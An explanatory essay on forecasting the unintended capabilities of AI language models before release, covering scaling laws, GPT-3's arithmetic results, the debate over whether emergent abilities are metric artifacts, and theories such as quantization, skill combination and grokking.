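# Forecasting the Unintended Capabilities of AI Models Before Release

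## Unintended capabilities and what it means to forecast them

An AI model's unintended capabilities are the things it can do that its developer did not select as training targets. Forecasting them means estimating what they will be before anyone has tested the model. A model has a capability if it can do something when suitably prompted, given tools or trained a little further, even if it usually doesn't do it. Most unintended capabilities are harmless, and many are welcome. But a model that writes working code can also help someone write malicious code, and a developer who learns this only after release has lost the chance to add safeguards first.

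According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. The difficulty starts with how developers make these models.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers, but not the rules the finished network follows. For example, they don't write any code for adding the tens column in a sum.

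In the initial stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the procedure then shifts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen:

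L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Log-perplexity is another name for this loss.

After pretraining produces a base model, post-training shapes how that model reasons and acts. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program verifies as correct. Developers choose which abilities to target at this stage, so an ability that was a by-product of pretraining in one model may be a deliberate goal of training in a later one.

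Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well using a scaling law, which is a fitted curve relating a model's loss or score to its size, its data or its training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training). In the simplest form, the loss L falls as a power of compute C, L = a·C^(−b), so every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if b were 0.05. This curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and developers can extend it to predict the loss of a model that does not exist yet.

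OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard example of how little the loss trend indicates about particular skills. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed the power law with only slight deviations. They also tested the models on arithmetic. Each prompt contained a few solved problems and one unsolved problem, the weights were not updated, and only exactly correct answers counted. On 2,000 random problems of each kind, GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit additions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time and anything harder less than 10% of the time.

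Nobody had trained these models to add. To check whether GPT-3 had seen the answers in training, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions. When GPT-3 answered wrongly, it had often failed to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than memory.

The loss curve gave no sign of this because loss is an average over all text, and very little text is arithmetic. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to being nearly certain of it. The average loss then falls by about seven millionths, which is too small to see on a graph. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than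 any one day. So developers find out what a new model can do mostly by trying it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the specifics of a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call such abilities emergent, and they use the word for two different things.

In the broad sense, an ability is emergent if nobody built it in. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". By that definition, nearly everything a language model does is emergent, including its use of grammar. CSET accepts that emergence is the rule in deep learning.

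In the narrow sense, which concerns scale, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it (Wei, Tay and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). Typically the score stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises steeply. For example, Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% for GPT-3, at 175 billion. A straight line through the results for the largest model below 6 billion (2.7 billion) and the 13-billion model, with size on a logarithmic axis, would have predicted about 20% for GPT-3.

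An ability can be emergent in the broad sense without being emergent in the narrow one. GPT-3's ability to answer trivia questions was just as undesigned as its arithmetic, but Brown and colleagues found that it grew smoothly with model size. It is therefore clearer to call undesigned abilities "unintended" and to keep "emergent" for those that appear with scale and that simple extrapolation fails to predict. Researchers separately dispute whether the jumps in performance are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring.

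Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, surveyed definitions of emergence and found no consensus, though the one from Wei and colleagues is the most common. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reject both senses of the word. In physics, they argue, emergence means that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description now predicts its behavior, as when fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Neither a jump in test scores nor an observer's surprise establishes this, and they say "learning" or "compression" would usually work instead. They are probably right about the word, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still has to know whether it has the ability. Their objection would change forecasting practice only if someone could measure the internal reorganization before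 the ability showed up in tests.

### When, how strong, and which

A forecaster can ask when a named ability will appear, how strong it will be in a given model, or which abilities will appear that nobody has thought to name.

Forecasts of when a capability will appear and how strong it will be can come from the same curve. Suppose a test gives each model a score, and someone plots the scores against training compute. The "when" forecast is the compute at which the curve reaches some threshold, and the "how strong" forecast is the curve's height at the compute planned for the next model. A good curve would give both, but the same mistake can cause a large error in one and a small error in the other. On a steep curve, misplacing the rise by a factor of two in compute might produce a forecast of 10% when the true score is 80%. The timing error would be modest. The *International AI Safety Report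 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and at that pace a factor of two amounts to about five months.

Forecasters can't predict which abilities a model will have by extrapolating a curve. Drawing a curve requires scores from a test, and someone has to think of an ability before they can write a test for it. Most forecasting methods, however refined, therefore apply only to abilities already on a list. As CSET puts it, "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure". This limit remains after the model is trained. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until some input happens to elicit them, and that both creators and users may be unaware of most of what a finished model can do.

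People can add to the list of capabilities to forecast. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, included dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 did no better than guessing, and Wei and colleagues proposed such tasks as prime candidates for future emergence. Developers also use threat modeling, in which they consider how someone could cause harm with a model and note the abilities each way would require. Both exercises identify abilities without giving a date or probability for them, and both miss any ability that no one thought of. The remaining option is open-ended probing, which can only be done once the model exists.

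### When the warning can come

A forecast is made before a model exists or before anyone has tested it, and states what the model will be able to do and how uncertain that prediction is. Detection, by contrast, is finding an ability by testing a trained model before release. Both can protect the public, but a forecast gives the developer more time to respond.

Before training a model, a developer can only forecast its capabilities, using evidence from smaller models, earlier models and expert judgment. This evidence is weak, but it is available while the developer can still change the data, tighten security or decide against the training run.

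Detection and forecasting overlap during training. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and developers can save and test copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints. When they find an ability in a checkpoint, they have detected it in that checkpoint and can use that result to forecast what the finished model will be able to do.

After training and before release, developers test the model itself. They no longer have to guess what a bigger network will be like, but the money is spent and a launch may be close. Good tests can also be slow to build. CSET notes that researchers needed almost a year after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to develop and run trials of whether such a model helps people plan biological attacks. (It did not seem to.)

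A model's abilities also depend on how it is used after its weights are finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, which a forecast from pretraining loss alone would leave out. For example, prompting models to work step by step sharply improved their addition of large numbers, with no increase in model size. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to write out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition in models from about 40 million parameters up, less than a four-thousandth the size of GPT-3. The scale at which models can add therefore depends on what they may write down before answering.

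### What makes a forecast scoreable

Many statements about future models are too vague ever to be proved wrong. Brown and colleagues write that they trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, would improve strongly with scale. They had therefore foreseen the direction of the change, although Bommasani and colleagues describe the ability as something no one had anticipated. But the hypothesis included no expected score for any task, so GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition could neither confirm nor refute it.

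To be scoreable, a forecast must name an ability, specify the test and the permitted help, set a threshold for having the ability, give a date or a scale, and include an uncertainty range. The choice of threshold can greatly change when an ability counts as having emerged. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy on addition was 8%, but a 50% threshold would put addition's emergence at 175 billion in the same data. The forecaster also has to commit in advance, because a curve fitted after the jump is not a forecast, even if it explains the jump well.

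Suppose a developer is about to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. The staff list 20 abilities, set a test and a pass mark for each, and write down the six tests they expect the new model to pass. Before release, they run all 20 tests on the trained model.

| | Model passed | Model did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had predicted a pass | 4 hits | 2 false alarms |
| Staff had predicted no pass | 3 misses | 11 correct all-clears |

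A hit is an ability that the staff forecast and then found. A miss is one that appeared without a forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast of an ability that did not appear. The staff forecast four of the seven abilities that appeared, a hit rate of 57%, and two of their six forecasts were false alarms. Neither figure means much alone, because forecasting all 20 abilities would have produced seven hits along with 13 false alarms, and forecasting none would have produced no false alarms. Although the staff failed to forecast the three misses, their own tests detected them in time.

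The uncertainty range needs a separate check. Say the staff forecast a score of 60% on one test, with an 80% chance that the result would fall between 45% and 75%, and the model scores 70%. That is inside the range, but a single result provides almost no evidence about the forecaster. Over many forecasts, such ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time, and they are too wide if they always contain it.

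Suppose a user discovers a 21st ability a month after release that the staff never listed. It counts as a miss for both the forecast and detection, and the hit rate drops to four in eight. No one knows how many more such abilities there are, so a hit rate computed from a list is at best an upper limit. The right-hand column of the table is also provisional, because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If someone later uses a better prompt to get the model past a test it failed, a false alarm may become a hit, or an all-clear may become a miss.

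## Reanalysis of benchmark scores: is sudden emergence an artifact of the metric?

Whether GPT-3's three-digit addition emerged at 13 billion or 175 billion parameters depends on the pass mark. Since 2023, researchers have argued over the more basic question of whether the sudden rise would appear at all if they scored the same answers differently. This matters to forecasters because they can extrapolate a gradual rise to a model that doesn't exist yet, but scores that stay at zero before leaping give them no trend to extrapolate.

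### The curves in dispute

Most of the argument concerns curves that Wei and colleagues compiled in 2022 from published scores for several model families, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted the scores against training compute in FLOPs (arithmetic operations) and looked for scores that stayed near chance and then rose sharply.

One of the curves shows scores on a BIG-bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and their scores began to rise at 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). LaMDA's scores began to rise at 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing up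 to about 10^22 FLOPs, and much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. But no Gopher model lies between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in compute, so these points don't show whether the score jumped or climbed steadily.

Two members of Wei's team labeled 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent (25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 only with PaLM) and 45 as tasks on which every model still scored at about chance. The other 40 fit none of these categories, in some cases because the task had too few questions. The team found no clear pattern in which kinds of task emerged. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly while "modified arithmetic" jumped, so the type of task would have been a poor basis for forecasts.

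### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), distinguish two properties of "emergent" abilities. Sharpness means that an ability goes from absent to present seemingly at once. Unpredictability means that nobody could foresee the scale at which the ability would appear. They attribute both mainly to the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score.

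Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly, as a power of its number of parameters N. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. If a tester gives credit only for a fully correct answer of L tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(c/N)^a)

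A tester could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. That comes to about L·(1 − p), which changes in step with p. For an answer of 20 tokens, the two ways of scoring compare like this:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
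| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the model makes half as many errors, but its all-or-nothing score on a 20-token answer rises by only 11 points. The score rises by another 70 points when accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99. The rise also comes at a larger scale when answers are longer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives that an answer with k parts becomes visible in the scores at a scale k^(1/a) times larger than a one-part answer does. If a were 0.5, a 20-token answer would need a model 400 times the size that a one-token answer needs.

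Small tests can also make a model's curve look flat while the model is improving. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, a model gets about one 20-token answer in 1,250 right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more than nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few models at the largest scales, which leaves gaps like the one in the Gopher series.

Jumps on multiple-choice tests would come from a cutoff, not from multiplying probabilities, because the answer is often a single token. A model earns the point when it puts more probability on the right option than on any other, so on a two-option question a shift from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success. Many questions may cross that line at around the same scale. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to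 clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the share of successful attempts rises sharply once the height gets close to a meter.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, all-or-nothing accuracy showed the familiar jump, but the same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

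Berti and colleagues are unconvinced by the reanalysis. They see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves, and they note that the plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The complaint about the axis is only half fair, because Schaeffer's team claimed that accuracy follows p^L, which can itself rise steeply. Berti and colleagues also complain that Schaeffer's team compared the formula with the data by eye and gave no error bounds. This matters more, because many curves would fit data from four models with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest.

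A survey of BIG-bench then tested whether emergence appears under any reasonable metric, as it should if it belongs to the model and the task. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task writers preferred ever showed it, and more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labeled emergent appeared under either exact string match or the multiple-choice point system. The 92% would mean little if nearly every task used those two metrics. The count of five also depends on a formula that divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues think the formula's cutoff of 100 for emergence is too strict. By their calculation, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump.

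Some of the jumps reported in the original claims may also be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by Schaeffer's count, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations. It would be surprising if none of them showed a jump by chance.

BIG-bench had published the LaMDA models' outputs, so Schaeffer's team could rescore them. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump suddenly under multiple-choice scoring, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

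Finally, the researchers tried to make abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models, where, to their knowledge, nobody had seen this happen. They trained small networks to compress photographs and redraw them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images redrawn with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got similar results with image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labeled several images correctly in a row. These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but not that this happened in any particular language task. For that, the argument depends on the GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

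Schaeffer and colleagues accept this limit, writing that some of the claimed abilities look like mirages but that large language models may still have genuinely emergent ones. Schaeffer was bolder in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That doesn't follow from the experiments, because the team drew smooth curves through the scores of existing models.

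### Users often need the whole answer

Jason Wei answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is still useless, even if it is perhaps closer than −2.591. Any rule for giving it partial credit, in his view, would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but off by 7,000.

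Barak makes a more general version of the point. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of a series of steps that must all succeed, and one mistake can cause every later step to fail. For such tasks, the right-hand column of the table above is the success rate. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish the task about a third of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. A slightly better model will finish it most of the time. That is a real jump in usefulness for the user, including an attacker whose task is a 20-step intrusion into a computer network.

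This reply is right about what matters to users, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer's explanation of the curves. It even relies on that explanation, since the whole task is hard because the probabilities of getting each part right multiply. If that explanation were complete, a forecaster could measure performance on the parts in small models and calculate when models will start to succeed at the whole task. Barak doubts that this is generally possible, because people often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable components until someone has solved it. In the arithmetic experiments, the components were digits, and the correct digits were known. It is much less clear what the components would be for finding a new kind of software flaw.

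### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Another reply is that some jumps remain even when the metric is smooth. In their original survey, Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved even at sizes where its scores were no better than random, which favors Schaeffer's account. But the loss curve also bent at the point where scores began to rise sharply, and in his blog post Wei highlights a task on transcribing phonetic symbols, where the bend was large and hard to predict.

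Wei and colleagues also reported that on three tasks with free-form answers, scores on metrics that give partial credit jumped at the same model scale as exact-match scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two of the metrics were BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that both are also sharp metrics. BLEU, for example, multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

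Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) posed a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets. Then they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Checkpoints with equal loss had about equal scores, whichever model they came from. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school math problems in GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

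Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics and still found a threshold. The probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise only below a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without knowing anything about the subject. At losses above the threshold, the models never beat 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in the LaMDA reanalysis. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than their estimate of the score from guessing on those four tasks.

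This is good evidence that a flat stretch can be real, but the team applied continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams and kept all-or-nothing scoring for the math problems. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the results show a change in slope rather than a sudden jump. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for models trained on that team's text with its tokenizer.

A flat average score can also hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models using a variant of the Brier score based only on the correct option's share of the probability. On this metric, performance improved smoothly with model size on Persian question answering, one of Wei's emergent tasks, but still rose sharply on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic. Wu and Lo then sorted the questions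 by difficulty. As models grew, they got better and then worse on the easy questions, and worse and then better on the hard ones. The two trends roughly canceled until a certain size, after which models improved on both.

A physics question from MMLU shows how a bigger model can do worse. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from". On average, the smaller models assigned 29% of their probability to the answer that would have been correct without the "doesn't", and 18% to the right answer. They had learned enough physics to favor that wrong answer but had not yet learned to handle the negation.

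Wu and Lo used these trends to forecast accuracy above the threshold from the models below it, and their forecast was closer than that of a standard S-shaped fit. But they relied partly on hindsight, because they located the threshold by looking at the finished curve and chose the shapes of their fitted lines to suit patterns they had already seen.

In a 2025 analysis described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Pooling so many model families could blur a jump that occurs at a different model size in each, so the result is more informative about the field as a whole than about one developer's next model.

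### What the evidence settles about sharpness and predictability

How sharply something changes does not determine how predictable it is. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a river that rises gradually can still flood a town unexpectedly.

The evidence is fairly clear that the sharpness of emergence depends on both the task and the metric. When long answers are scored by exact match, small errors compound enough to produce a steep rise, so a claim of emergence based only on such scores should carry little weight. On MMLU, however, a bend in the curve remains under the continuous metrics that researchers have tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, likewise concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported cases, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and inside the networks.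 Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that random variation between training runs accounts for some jumps, even with continuous metrics.

Before claiming a sharp jump, researchers can run some checks that take little effort. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing their worked examples, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

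The reanalysis of metrics has not settled whether sudden improvements can be predicted. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that "these abilities are still unpredictable" because Schaeffer's team hadn't explained how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when. Wei similarly said in 2023 that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let people forecast the metric they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had smooth loss curves for six tasks and still couldn't predict where the scores would start rising sharply. Researchers have since built methods aimed at this problem, such as PassUntil, which detects very rare successes in small models.

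Even an excellent forecast of per-token accuracy is hard to convert into a precise forecast of whole-answer accuracy. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates a smooth curve and predicts that the next model's per-token accuracy will be 0.95, give or take 0.02. For a 20-token answer, that range corresponds to a whole-answer accuracy between 23% and 54%.

Even those figures assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. At a per-token accuracy of 0.95, a model averages one error per 20-token answer. If every answer contains exactly one error, the model gets none right, but if all the errors fall in 5% of the answers, it gets 95% right. The per-token curve would be identical in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how errors cluster and whether they will cluster the same way in a larger model.

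A sharp threshold would be no obstacle to forecasting if developers knew where it was. They can predict loss fairly well, so if they knew that MMLU scores start rising sharply at a loss of 2.2, they could work out how much compute a model would need to get there. But the threshold is hard to find before models reach it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult datasets. Someone who had only those results would have had no reason to expect a threshold at 2.2.

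People have misread flat benchmark curves before. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. As Wei and colleagues recount, the GPT-3 team suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance. A forecaster who had taken GPT-3's flat curve as a limit of the design would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would also score at chance.

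### Why a smooth curve needs a chosen task

A better metric does not help forecasters predict abilities they haven't thought to test, because every smooth score curve in this dispute depends on someone first choosing a task. To compute token edit distance, a tester needs a set of questions, the correct answer to each, and a rule for partial credit. Measuring the probability of the correct answer also requires knowing that answer.

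Schaeffer and colleagues plotted GPT-3's smooth arithmetic curve in 2023, three years after OpenAI published the model and its arithmetic scores. By then everyone knew which task to examine. If OpenAI had tracked token edit distance on addition while training its smaller models, it might well have predicted GPT-3's ability to add. But it would have learned nothing from that curve about unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, which would each have needed a separate test. A developer that keeps its smaller models can plot the missing curve once someone names the task, but the large model may already be in use by then.

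*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that models trained to predict human writing may not develop abilities unknown to humans. Even within that limit, they could develop a very wide range of abilities. The limit would also offer little reassurance about reinforcement learning, since the paper cites a 2017 reinforcement learning system whose strategies were new to people.

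## Theory and controlled training runs: why abilities appear when they do

A forecaster who extends a score curve has to choose a task and have scores from existing models. A forecaster with a good theory of learning would need less, because the theory would predict the order in which abilities appear and the rough scale at which each one appears. No such theory exists for large language models, but two partial theories make definite predictions, and researchers have trained hundreds of small models under controlled conditions to see what happens when an ability appears.

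### Many small skills behind one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain why loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. They propose that a network learns many small, separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list.

They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that it learns quanta in order of usefulness, starting with those that reduce the loss most. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum on the list helps to predict a share of tokens

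p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning any quantum cuts the loss by the same amount on the tokens that use it. A network with the first n quanta still lacks all the later ones, so its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of their shares:

L_n − L_∞ ∝ Σ (k > n) k^(−(1+α)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

Here L_∞ is the loss of a network that has learned every quantum. The result is a smooth power law, even though every step along it is a small jump. To include model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum uses the same number of parameters, so a network ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta.

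They tested the idea on artificial data whose skills they knew. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles at once. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string added up to an odd or an even number. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following a power law. The average loss fell smoothly with more parameters, data or training, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common puzzles.

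The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia, a series of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since some number of quanta will fit almost any curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

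They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same part of the smallest Pythia model. If the groups are quanta, the way loss falls across the Pythia series implies that their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent of −1.24 agrees with this prediction, but its uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the test was very unlikely to fail.

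The theory appeals to forecasters because it ties when a skill appears to how often the skill is useful. With Pythia's α of 0.083, a skill that is useful a tenth as often as another lies about 8.4 times further down the list. If the common skill first appears in models with 1 billion parameters, the rare one should appear at about 8.4 billion. Michaud and colleagues point out that anyone who could estimate how often a skill is used in the training text could forecast it this way.

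Nobody knows how to make that estimate for an ability that matters, such as finding software flaws. The relevant number is how often the skill would make the next token easier to predict, and counting documents about software flaws doesn't measure that. An ability that needs several quanta also won't appear until the model has learned the rarest of them, so the forecaster would need to know every quantum the ability requires.

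The order of learning may not depend on frequency alone, either. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent but suspect that some are prerequisites for others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. It proposes that a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, fits the data on training time better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where developers are running out of new text, and infers that parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn. If so, a forecast based on size alone would overestimate what a model can learn when unique data is scarce.

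### Combinations of skills

Understanding most text requires several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023) use a classic example in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand this sentence, a reader has to work out who "they" are, recognize that "because" introduces a reason, and know something about demonstrations.

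In their theory, each passage of text comes from a random draw of k skills, and understanding the passage requires all of them. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on comprehension questions about random passages that need the skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that need both. They assume that the rate of wrong answers closely tracks the model's excess loss, the part of the loss that is not due to the inherent unpredictability of language. Under the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss.

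Arora and Goyal's central argument compares two hypothetical models. One makes a serious mistake in 10% of passages, and the other, which is ten times larger, does so in 5%. Suppose we join the passages at random in twos. A joined passage contains a mistake if either half does, so the larger model fails on at most 10% of them. If each original passage requires k skills, a joined passage requires 2k, or k pairs. The larger model is therefore in the same position with pairs of skills as the smaller model is with single skills. Arora and Goyal also prove that, once the error rate is low enough, random mixing prevents the mistakes from being concentrated in a large share of the skills or pairs.

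Each further tenfold increase doubles the size of the combinations, to groups of four and then eight. Arora and Goyal imagine a language with 10,000 skills and a model that becomes good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most groups of eight. Those 10,000 skills make 10^32 ordered groups of eight, so the training text could contain only a minute fraction of them. If the theory is right, a model will have vastly more abilities than a search of its training data could reveal.

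The theory predicts that models learn individual skills before combinations of them, and there is some direct evidence for this. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before composite ones. But the theory predicts timing only relative to the scale at which a model became good at single skills, which someone has to measure, and it doesn't identify the skills that a real task requires. Arora and Goyal add that they can't predict how quickly loss falls within a subject such as mathematics or coding, where a forecaster would most want to know.

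The guarantee is also a lower bound on performance, so combinations should appear no later than the theory implies but could appear earlier. A developer worried about a dangerous ability needs the opposite assurance, that it will not appear before some scale.

Theories of this kind differ on whether the ability to combine skills appears suddenly. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the better description, since most tasks improve gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model can combine skill A with C if it has seen enough text that combines A with B and B with C. With little training text, few skills are linked this way. Past a certain compute budget, the links connect most of the skills, and the ability to combine most pairs appears abruptly.

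### Learning behind a flat score

Some small networks learn for a long time before their scores show it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. A network that saw half the table reached almost perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to reach the same accuracy there. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

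In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network, which had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, using five frequencies. Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how well the network would have done with those frequencies alone.

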